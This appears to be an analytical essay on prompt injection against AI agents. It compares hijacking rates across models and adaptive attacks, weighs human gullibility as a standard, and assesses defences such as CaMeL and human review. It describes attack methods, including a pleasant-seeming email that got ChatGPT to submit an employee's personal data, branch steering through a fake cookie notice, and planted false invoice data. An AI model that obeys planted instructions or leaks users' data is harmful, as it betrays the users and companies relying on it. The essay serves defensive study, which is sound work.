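Reasoning before acting didn't consistently protect the models. It helped Opus 4.8 in coding, where the hijacking rate without reasoning was 17.44%. In the browser, Opus 4.8 was hijacked more often with reasoning (31.5%) than without it (17.8%).

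Anthropic has also stopped using ART, because its models were at or near the best possible score. The replacement, also from Gray Swan, contains 1,130 attacks on 28 new scenarios. The chance of at least one successful attack in 15 tries was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. It was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models had no extra safeguards in this test, while the others may have had some. The 2.0% is not comparable to the 63% for Opus 4.5, because the attacks, the scenarios and the number of tries all changed.

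OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar improvement, with the success rate of hidden-instruction attacks falling from 3.77% to 0.21%. The test used GPT-Red's attacks, and OpenAI had trained Astra with the same approach, so the result can't establish whether the 0.21% rate would hold against other attackers. KataGo still lost to new attacks after similar training.

Which model is easiest to hijack can depend on the attacker, as the three versions of GPT-5.6 show. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own success rates for hidden instructions as 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, which makes Luna the hardest to hijack. On Gray Swan's new test, Luna was the easiest, with at least one of 15 attacks succeeding 43.9% of the time, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol.

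### Attackers who adapt

Gray Swan's tests replay a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker whose text fails can rewrite it and try again. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the difference this makes on 1,024 browser tasks.

| Model | Original attack | Up to 64 attempts, revised after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
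| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

Kimi K2 did much better than Sonnet 5 against the fixed attacks, but when the attacker could adapt, Kimi K2 was the worst of the seven models tested and Sonnet 5 was the best.

Some of the increase could come from having 64 tries instead of one. For GPT-5.5, 64 independent tries at 0.49% each would succeed on 27% of tasks if all tasks were equally difficult, and on fewer if difficulty varied. The actual rate was 65%, so the revised attacks must have been better than the originals. The same is true for Kimi K2, where repetition alone could explain a rate of at most 32%. For Sonnet 5, repetition alone could have produced a higher rate than the one observed, so the calculation doesn't show whether the revised attacks were better.

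Most of these successful attacks changed what the agent wrote in its answer, which is less alarming and was much easier than making it change something in the application it was using. Against Sonnet 5, attackers changed the answer on 40.57% of the relevant tasks and got the agent to change the application on 7.90%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%.

Separate defences that developers add to an agent have often done badly against attackers who adapt. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested 11 of them on a browser agent. Against one, SnapGuard, attackers succeeded 15.9% of the time before adapting and 80.6% afterwards. Against most of the others, they succeeded at least 87% of the time even before adapting. The average success rate after adaptation was 92%. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr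 and colleagues, as showing that adaptive attacks easily get past defences that had reported attack success rates of zero.

Training the model itself to resist hijacking looks more promising. *PIPETTE* (2026) proposes one such method and tests it on 40 task pairs with two search programs that revise their attacks after each failure. The programs succeeded on at most 10% of the pairs against any model trained this way. When one of those models was trained with a rival method instead, one of the programs succeeded on 30% of the pairs, compared with 5% under PIPETTE. This is evidence that adaptive attacks don't defeat every defence. But the models were fairly small, 40 pairs is a small sample, and the search programs used general-purpose instructions, so an attacker who knew about PIPETTE might do better.

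A low rate can also mean that the attacker had no early successes to learn from. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes another training method, describes an attempt to test the method with a program that improves its attacks by learning from those that succeed. Against most of the models, the program never succeeded, so it could not improve. The paper rightly does not count this as robustness. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in Go by first training their adversary against weak versions of KataGo, and a patient attacker could presumably do something similar with agents.

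### Whether Opus 5 changed the picture

When Opus 5 came out in July 2026, its system card reported no successful prompt injections in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this "a big deal", given that OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted the same system card under a more modest title.

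The Decoder mentioned that the zero for Opus 5 depended on auto mode, and the result is mostly evidence about auto mode. Of 1,290 attempts in the browser test, about 406 succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and one succeeded with auto mode on. For Mythos 5, auto mode reduced successes from about 383 to none. Opus 5 without safeguards let through about 48 attacks, or 3.70%. If auto mode stops all but one in 400 of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the expected number of successes against Opus 5 with auto mode is about 0.1, so a zero was likely and adds little to the evidence from the 3.70% rate. The older Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 without safeguards, at 0.93%.

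The zero also has a margin of error. If attackers could break 2.3% of scenarios like these, a sample of 129 would still contain no successes about one time in twenty. Each scenario got only ten attempts, compared with 200 in the coding and desktop tests. Anthropic calls the browser test adaptive but doesn't report that anyone reworked the attacks specifically to get past auto mode. It argues that an attack must beat the incoming filter and the action blocker independently. Both are therefore unlikely to fail by accident, but an attacker can search for text that beats both. Anthropic had published results from a public bug bounty for earlier models, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when the card came out.

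This is consistent with OpenAI's concession, which was about eliminating the attack, since a rate can fall a long way without reaching zero. It is also consistent with the argument by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. A test can show that known attacks fail, but without that separation no current design rules out unknown ones.

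His argument gives a reason to expect that the rate will never be exactly zero, but not that it will stay high. Opus 5 is good evidence that developers can reduce it quickly, at least against the attackers they test with. Anthropic also has a fair point that its tests favor attackers, because real attackers don't know the details of the deployment they are attacking. So there seems to have been meaningful progress since Opus 4.5, but not enough to call the problem "solved", as The Decoder did.

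The risk of using an agent depends on how many attacks it receives as well as how often they succeed. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outside items a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. (Both numbers are made up.) If malicious items succeed 0.2% of the time, the rate for a single attack on Opus 5 in Gray Swan's new test, the agent is hijacked about once every 14 years. If attackers have first refined their text until it works 30% of the time, the agent is hijacked about once a month.

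## Whether exploitable humans are a fair standard

Whether it is acceptable for strangers to hijack an agent once a month, or once in 14 years, depends partly on who would otherwise do the work. Today that is usually a person. Strangers deceive people too, but companies hire people anyway. This suggests that AI could take over most paid work without being hard to fool, as long as it is no easier to fool than the people it replaces.

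### The customer-service worker

The best version of this argument is in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Its example is a customer-support worker who can give out gift cards and refunds for an employer. Some customers may falsely claim that a refund never arrived, or threaten harm to get one. The employer expects some of these attempts to work, so it uses software with fixed rules to limit how much a customer can get back and to flag likely phishing emails (messages that impersonate someone trustworthy to get money or passwords). OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls a person in the agent's position should have, and then build them.

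OpenAI makes this comparison because prompt injections have come to resemble scams. Early ones were bare commands, placed, for example, in a Wikipedia article, and models often obeyed them. Newer ones look like office correspondence. In 2025, outside researchers showed OpenAI an email that opens with a pleasantry, mentions a meeting the previous Thursday and lists some tasks for a restructuring. One task is to find an employee's name and address, and the email tells the reader's AI assistant that it is fully authorised to submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, this worked on ChatGPT 50% of the time when the user had asked for deep research on the day's emails about new employees. Filters usually miss such emails because they would have to recognise a lie, often without the necessary context.

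OpenAI also expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist this kind of manipulation better than a person would, though it says using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost. It offers no evidence for this expectation, and more capable models weren't reliably harder to hijack in the Gray Swan competition. But the rest of the argument doesn't depend on the expectation, because a refund limit that contains the damage from a gullible employee should also contain the damage from a program that is as easy to fool.

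The argument holds only if people are fairly easy to deceive and deceived AI agents do damage in roughly the way deceived people do.

### How easily people are deceived

In 2025, people reported almost $20.9 billion in losses from online crime to the FBI, 26% more than the year before. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* notes that an unknown number of victims never report. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, about 453,000 of the complaints concerned fraud and reported losses of more than $17.7 billion, or roughly $39,000 per complaint. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center attributes $8.6 billion to investment scams, $2.1 billion to fake technical or customer support and $929 million to romance and similar confidence scams. People lost another $3 billion to business email compromise, in which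 a criminal typically poses as a boss or supplier and gets an employee to send a payment.

US output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so the reported total is about 0.07% of it. Even if true losses were ten times higher, they would be less than 1% of output. That is decent evidence that an economy can tolerate exploitable workers. But the losses would presumably be much larger if banks, employers and individuals didn't put so much effort into avoiding fraud, and the total doesn't include that effort.

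Business email compromise is the closest of these crimes to prompt injection, since the attack arrives in an inbox and the victim is doing a job. Employers try to prevent it through training. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested such training in a randomised experiment that sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. Witts reports in *Phishing Training Falls Short* that training reduced phishing rates by just 1.7%. Employees who had recently taken the annual security course did about as badly as those who had taken it many months earlier. People who completed an interactive lesson failed 19% less often afterwards, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Cybersecurity training fails to stop phishing*, but very few completed one, and those who did may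 have been more careful to begin with.

People look much less exploitable in experiments with adversarial images. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool ten image classifiers at once and showed them to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. People made more mistakes on these images than on the originals or on photographs with the same alteration added upside down, so the pattern mattered and not just the amount of noise. With no time limit, people generally classified the altered images correctly.

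*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used a more sensitive test and found that adversarial changes influenced people even without a time limit. Participants looked at two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. With changes of at most 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, they chose the version altered toward the named category 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A neural network not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) had earlier found, using other images, that people's agreement with networks fell to near chance under stricter controls.

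So people are far more robust than networks against these images. But the researchers designed the images to fool networks, and Elsayed and colleagues allow that people may be just as vulnerable to images designed to fool people.

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes attacks designed for people. In one experiment, a person repeatedly chose between two squares, and before each choice a program decided whether each square would give a reward. The program had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so neither was better overall. It still got people to choose its target square 70% of the time. It tended to put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one.

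Another experiment was closer to a real fraud. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with a program. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the program set the repayment. A program trained to maximise its own earnings made generous repayments at first, cut them once people trusted it, and paid nothing in the last round.

These were small games, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary conversation in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after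 talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

In a separate test, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Someone who changes their mind because of true facts hasn't been exploited, so these results don't measure gullibility directly. But participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false (the correlation was 0.05), which would help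 a fraudster.

AI's effect on opinions mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants contacted again five to ten months later. This fading matters for politics but not much for fraud, because by then the victim has already sent the money. A bigger reason for caution is that the participants had volunteered for a paid study. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and someone approached by a stranger might not stay that long.

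If attackers use systems like these, people will become easier to exploit than the 2025 fraud figures suggest. AI agents would then meet the standard of "no worse than a person" more easily, even though no one would be safer.

### What protects people

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a Schneier on Security essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, describes the layers of defence that stop a drive-through worker from handing over the contents of the cash drawer when a customer asks for them along with a burger. People have instincts about what is normal, and are especially careful about things they can't undo. They learn from dealing with others whom to trust, and feelings such as anger and guilt make them reward cooperation and punish betrayal. Their employers give them procedures, approvals and a manager to ask. They also have what the essay calls an "interruption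 reflex", which makes them stop and reconsider when something feels off.

Schneier and Raghavan think language models lack most of this. Models have no separate channel for instructions, tend to answer when they should ask, and have been trained to please. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that current models are "far more gullible than people", and give the example of a Taco Bell ordering system that reportedly crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water.

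The essay admits that human defences fail too. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man phoned fast-food restaurants claiming to be a police officer and, over long calls, talked managers into strip-searching employees. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites cult members who lost their possessions, their liberty and sometimes their lives, even though humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them.

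Machines can also use some of the human defences. An employer can require an AI agent to get approvals, just as it requires a cashier to, which is roughly what OpenAI proposes. Schneier and Raghavan call the missing interruption reflex an engineering deficiency and the overconfidence a training choice, so developers could presumably improve both. There is some sign of this already. After OpenAI updated its Atlas browser, the agent that had sent the resignation letter noticed the planted instructions and asked the user what to do. It is harder to see how an engineer would supply the years of social experience that let a cashier recognise an odd request she has never heard before.

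The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to an earlier OpenAI post, from December 2025, that likened prompt injection to scams and social engineering (tricking people into giving up money, information or access). It argues that scams exploit human inattention and trust, whereas prompt injection exploits a flaw in the architecture of language models. Users can learn to spot a scam, but only developers can fix the models, so the comparison shifts responsibility onto users or makes the failures seem acceptable.

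The Decoder is right that users can't train the flaw away. But for an employer deciding whether to use an agent, the difference between the causes of human and AI failures matters only if it changes the size or pattern of the losses. The claim that people can be trained is also weaker than it sounds, because the healthcare employees gained little from training. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 was far harder to hijack than Opus 4.8. Recent experience suggests that developers can make models more resistant to attacks faster than employers can do the same for staff, even if developers can't stop every attack.

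The concern about responsibility applies less to OpenAI's March 2026 post, which describes defenses that rely mainly on limits built into the system. Users still have some responsibility. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, OpenAI's software either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

A human clerk may also lose her job for ignoring the rules, which gives her a reason to check a strange request and a much stronger reason not to help the thief. The risk of being fired does less to prevent honest mistakes. But people, including Go experts, remember being cheated, unlike a frozen program, and a clerk who has paid one fake invoice can warn her colleagues.

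An attacker can't practise on that clerk either, because every failed attempt might alert her and she can only read so many emails. But anyone can buy access to most of the models that companies use, or download some of them, and try thousands of attacks without the target company seeing them. Dezfouli and colleagues couldn't feasibly train their program against human players because people respond slowly and the program needed a very large number of games. For the game with two squares, they instead trained a neural network to imitate 484 earlier players and let the program practise on the imitation. The program then steered the imitation to its target 76.4% of the time and real people 70% of the time. So an attacker with a good model of people can rehearse, though a clerk at work is much harder to imitate than someone choosing between two squares.

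### Ten thousand employees and ten thousand copies

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, and a fraudulent email has a 2% chance of fooling each of them, independently of the others. On average, 200 will fall for it. The standard deviation is 14, so the number will almost always be between 160 and 240.

Now suppose the company replaces them with 10,000 copies of one model, and the email has a 2% chance of working on that model. If it works on one copy, it works on all of them. The email still works on 200 copies on average, but in any given case it works on either all 10,000 or none.

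Both cases fit one formula. If each of *n* workers has a probability *p* of falling for the email, and any two of them have a correlation ρ, the variance of the number who fall for it is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

This gives a standard deviation of 14 for the employees (ρ = 0) and 1,400 for the copies (ρ = 1). Even a correlation of 0.01 gives a standard deviation of about 141.

Which workforce is safer depends on what the attacker wants. If one stolen password is enough to get into the company's network, the copies are safer, because among 10,000 people somebody will almost certainly fall for the email. If the attacker wants refunds instead, and each worker can issue at most $50, an attack on the employees costs the company about $10,000. An attack on the copies usually costs it nothing, but one time in fifty it costs $500,000. A company that can absorb a steady loss might not survive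 a rare one fifty times as large, especially if more than refunds is at stake.

The averages are equal only if the attacker sends the first email they write. If each new email has its own 2% chance of working on the model, an attacker who tries 35 has a 51% chance of finding one that works. If they test the emails on their own copy of the model, they can send the company only one that works. By contrast, an email that has fooled one employee still has only a 2% chance of fooling the next, as long as employees fail independently.

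The example exaggerates the difference, partly because real employees don't fail independently. They work under the same procedures and know the same bosses' names. Dezfouli and colleagues also found weaknesses that people share. In a third experiment, players had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The program chose the order of the symbols without seeing how any individual player responded. Players averaged 11.7 errors in 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

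Copies of a model also don't all behave alike, because they work for different users, read different documents and usually have some randomness in their output. The restructuring email worked on ChatGPT only half the time, even when the user made the same request. If an attack has a 4% chance of working on the model at all, and then works on half the copies, the average is still 200 hijacked agents, and the standard deviation falls only from 1,400 to 980. The worst case is about 5,000 hijacked agents, down from 10,000 but still far worse than anything likely to happen with the employees.

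Using several models would help more if their weaknesses were unrelated. With 2,000 copies of each of five such models, the standard deviation is about 626 copies, and the chance of losing all 10,000 copies to one email is about 3 in a billion. The chance of losing at least 2,000 rises to almost 10%, because any of the five models might fail.

Unfortunately, models share many weaknesses. Elsayed and colleagues tested their altered images on two classifiers they hadn't used to make them, and the attacks succeeded 57 to 89% of the time. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other models, though attacks collected from Qwen never worked on Opus 4.5. So using several models protects against an attacker who has practised on a weak model, but much less against one who has beaten a strong one.

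People and models may differ more than models differ from one another. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a program to steer people toward a target choice. When they used it on a simple learning algorithm, the algorithm chose the target only 55.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% when the program had been trained against that algorithm. The algorithm was much simpler than a language model, so this is only weak evidence, but it suggests that keeping some people in a workforce of agents could limit a shared failure more than adding another model would.

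Once a developer knows about an attack, it can update every copy at about the same time, which no employer can do with its staff. If 500 copies an hour open the malicious email and a fix takes four hours, the attacker hijacks 2,000 of them instead of 10,000. But somebody has to notice the attack first, and hijacked agents often give no sign of it in their replies. An attacker who can reach all the copies at once also leaves no time for a fix. And a patch that stops one attack may not stop a slightly different one, as happened with the repairs to KataGo.

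### What remains of the comparison

The comparison with people is a good reason to think that AI can do most paid work without being impossible to fool. People can be fooled too, and fraud costs the economy a small share of its output. OpenAI's advice to assume that some deception will succeed, and to limit the harm it can do, is also sound. It applies even if models are easier to fool than people, as Schneier and Raghavan believe, though the limits would then have to be tighter.

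It is much less safe to conclude that an agent is acceptable once a typical attack is no more likely to fool it than to fool a person. None of the experiments on people compared them with agents doing the same job and facing the same hostile messages, so it isn't clear which agents would meet this standard. Even an agent that met it could be a greater risk than a person, because an attacker could practise in private and then use one successful attack on every copy. An employer would also need to know how many copies one attack could reach and how soon anyone would notice.

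This affects the refund limit in OpenAI's example. A limit on each customer's refund works for human staff partly because they rarely all make the same mistake at the same time. For copies of one model, the company would also need to limit the total they can refund in a given period, such as an hour. This second limit protects only the company that sets it, and the same attack may work on every other company that uses the model.

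## Building dependable systems from exploitable models

Ordinary software can enforce a refund limit without reading the customer's message. Engineers can try to limit an agent's other actions in the same way. If they succeed, a company could run a dependable system on a model that strangers can fool.

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program with special powers that someone without those powers tricks into using them. Programmers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. Such access may be tolerable if the agent can only read a public timetable, but not if it can make bank transfers.

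### From the stranger to the damage

OpenAI applies source-sink analysis, a method from older security engineering. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email or a web page. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. An attacker needs both, so the designer looks for every route from a source to a sink and removes or guards it.

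Suppose a company has an agent that pays invoices received by email. The inbox is a source, since anyone can write to it. The payment tool is a sink, and so is the ability to send email, because a hijacked agent could forward private documents. The designer can remove the agent's ability to send email, since it doesn't need that to pay invoices. But the route from the inbox to the payment tool has to stay, because the agent's job is to pay the invoices that arrive there.

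OpenAI's check on information leaving ChatGPT guards one such sink. The same check covers pages the agent opens in Atlas and searches it makes during deep research. Even opening a page can leak data, because the web address can carry stolen text to whoever runs the site.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, has a simpler rule for preventing data theft. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world in one agent. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to reach the agent or no way to get the data out. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", discussed in Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025), applies this idea by limiting each agent to two such properties.

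Developers can apply these rules without estimating how often attacks succeed, but many useful agents need all three properties. An assistant that answers email has to read strangers' messages, look things up in the user's files and send replies. Willison's rule also covers only data theft, and the invoice agent could pay a criminal without leaking any documents.

David C passes on another rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's level. No company lets strangers use its payment system, so an agent that has opened a stranger's invoice shouldn't be able to pay anyone. Taken literally, this rules out the invoice agent, unless one part reads the email and a separate part decides on payments.

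### An invoice agent with guarantees

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed such a separation, with one model that can act and another that reads. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich developed it into a system called CaMeL, which they presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user tells a CaMeL agent to pay this week's invoices if they match an open order. The agent then works as follows:

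1. A trusted model, the planner, receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but never any emails. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the emails, gets the details of each invoice, looks up the order and makes the payment if they match.
2. A second model, the reader, goes through each email and fills in a fixed form with the order number, the amount and the account number. It has no tools.
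3. An interpreter (software that runs the program line by line) tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from an email inherits the email's tag. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's rules and allows or refuses the action.

If an email contains an order to transfer $40,000 to a stranger, the planner never receives that order. The reader might follow it, but the most it can do is put wrong values in the form.

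Wrong values can still do a lot of harm. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that Debenedetti and colleagues found this flaw in his two-model design. For example, a criminal posing as a real supplier might give a new account number. The planner's program is correct and the reader copies the number accurately, but the company pays the criminal. This is ordinary invoice fraud, so there are no hidden instructions for a filter to detect.

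CaMeL's tags are there to stop it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of CaMeL, give a suitable rule:

**AG**(send_money → ¬(recipient tainted ∨ amount tainted))

**AG** means "at every point on every path the program could take", and a value is tainted if it comes from an untrusted source. So the program may never send money if the email supplied the account number or the amount. It must take both from the company's own records and use the email only to find the right order.

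The company must still decide whether to treat the account number as tainted, because the program found it in a trusted record but looked up that record using an order number from a stranger's email. If the account number counts as tainted, the agent can't pay anything. If it doesn't, a criminal can make the company pay a genuine supplier too early, which is a nuisance but earns the criminal nothing. A new supplier has no record, so the interpreter has to refuse the payment or ask a person.

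CaMeL would check this rule just before the payment. Nikolaou and colleagues check it before the program starts, by translating the program into a map of all the paths it could take. If a path breaks a rule, their system shows the planner that path and prompts it for a new program. This avoids spending hours on a task only to have the last step refused. However, the map simplifies loops, so the system sometimes rejects safe programs.

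With correct rules and a correct interpreter, the company is protected even if every malicious email fools the reader. This also takes care of much of the worry about ten thousand copies of one model failing together, since the rule about account numbers binds them all. (A mistake in the rule would also affect them all.)

Filters can't offer this kind of assurance. Willison argues that catching 99% of attacks "is a failing grade" in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. He is right about secrets, since nobody can take back a leaked file. His standard seems too strict for $50 refunds, where a company could accept a few losses. Imperfect defences also give defenders time. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so a company that logs failed actions may notice the attempts early.

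### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL doesn't have to recognise an attack, but *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that this type of defence needs a clear specification of what the agent is supposed to do. That is a drawback, since agents are useful largely because nobody has to write such a specification.

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, to test an agent built on GPT-5.2. They gave the agent 96 ordinary tasks and then tried 108 attacks that plant false data instead of instructions.

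| Protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.5% | 49.1% |
| Random labels on data fields | 83.3% | 28.7% |
| Progent (rules on which actions are allowed) | 81.4% | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict setting | 36.5% | 0% |

CaMeL's strict setting also tracks indirect influence, such as when an email determines whether a step happens without supplying a value. This setting stopped every attack, but it also blocked legitimate work, and the number of tasks the agent completed fell from 83 to 35 out of 96.

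CaMeL's normal setting let 23.1% of the attacks through. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug that removed the tag when the reader extracted a value from a document. In the invoice example, the criminal's account number would have come out of the email looking trustworthy. The bug was an error in implementing a sound design, a common problem in security that programmers can fix.

More conventional attacks, which use hidden instructions, succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the agent with no added protection. AgentDojo's standard attacks are therefore too weak to show what CaMeL adds to a strong model. The reason to want a guarantee is to protect against attackers who adapt their methods.

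*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller performance loss on industrial maintenance tasks, where one agent assigns work to four others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These agents had no rules about data, so the loss came from separating planning from reading. An invoice agent would need such rules and would presumably lose more.

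Most of the failures happened because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If an invoice contains a note that the order has been split in two, an ordinary agent can look for the second order, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for a split order.

This is harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, where almost anything might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote programs with many checks and alternatives, averaging about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. The protected system kept up to 57% of the performance of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 when a task counted as done if any of five programs worked, but 28% with only one program per task. The 57% figure is of little use to someone who can't tell which of the five programs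 worked, or can't undo what the other four did.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The attacker can't add a step to the program but may be able to choose among the steps already there. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Their planner routinely included a step for closing cookie notices, so they put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. They tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check, but attacks got past both. Rules about data don't help much here, because the same click could close a notice or confirm a purchase.

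An attacker can also corrupt what the agent tells its user. In the Gray Swan competition, a planted email did this to hide a contract deadline. Under CaMeL, the assistant couldn't mark the message about the deadline as read unless the program included that step. But the model that writes the summary would still read the planted email and might leave out the deadline. Choi and colleagues had to extend CaMeL's rules to cover the agent's final answer.

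The guarantee also does not extend from one agent to a team. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent fetched the data, which contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent put the resulting summary into its request to a third agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers repaired this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. In tests on five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the repair. For the two strongest models, the repair lowered task success on the maintenance benchmark by less than one further percentage point.

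So CaMeL protects well against attacks that try to make the agent do something new, but less well against attacks that distort what it was already going to do. The first kind is much worse for the invoice agent. But someone attacking an agent that summarises the news may only want to distort its summaries.

### The price of human review

When the interpreter can't approve a payment, it can ask a person. Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a month and a clerk needs six minutes for each, or 100 hours in all. The agent is 50 times faster, but 5% of the original working time has to stay with human reviewers. The agent does its 95 hours' worth of work in 1.9 hours, and the reviewers take five. In general, if people keep a share *h* of the original working time and the agent does the rest *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is

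1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Amdahl's law gives a speed-up here of 1/(0.05 + 0.95/50), or about 14. However fast the agent gets, the speed-up can't exceed 1/0.05, or 20. An agent ten times faster would only raise it from 14 to 19. Reducing human review from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to about 34.

Whether this is a serious loss depends on why the company wanted the agent. If it wanted to save on wages, it has already saved 95 of every 100 hours, and full automation would save only five more. If it wanted speed, review now takes up most of the remaining time. The company can hire more reviewers to work in parallel, but each invoice that needs a decision still waits until one of them is free.

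Five hours of review is also only 18 seconds per invoice, and a person who has to approve 1,000 payments in a row will soon approve them without looking. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this problem, calling it user fatigue. Choi and colleagues found a worse one. Three coding agents they attacked asked for permission before running commands, but justified each request with the false data that had fooled them. A developer could have caught the attack by checking the original source, but then there would have been little point in having the agent check it.

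The five hours are better spent on 50 invoices, selected by the interpreter, at the full six minutes each. The interpreter can send a person every invoice with a new supplier or a changed account number, and the person can phone the supplier instead of reading the agent's explanation. But outsiders then influence how much review there is. If attackers send enough dubious invoices to raise the human share to 20%, the speed-up falls below 5.

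People also have to do the tasks that a protected agent fails to complete. A simple estimate assumes that all tasks take equally long and that somebody notices every failure. With AgentDojo's completion rates, an agent 50 times faster than a person then gives an overall speed-up of 6.6 without protection and 1.6 under strict CaMeL. The 13-point loss for the strongest models is much smaller, but if it took an agent from a hypothetical 90% of tasks to 77%, the speed-up would still fall from about 8.5 to 4.

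Some developers prefer to automate the approvals. In 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, for customers on three of its plans, according to Willison's collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. This removes most of the waiting, but auto mode only makes failures rare and can't rule them out.

### Fast, smart and secure

In their essay for Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan suggest that agents "probably" face a trilemma, in which people want them to be fast, smart and secure but can have only two of the three. For a drive-through, Schneier and Raghavan would choose fast and secure, by training an agent narrowly on food orders and having it pass everything else to a manager.

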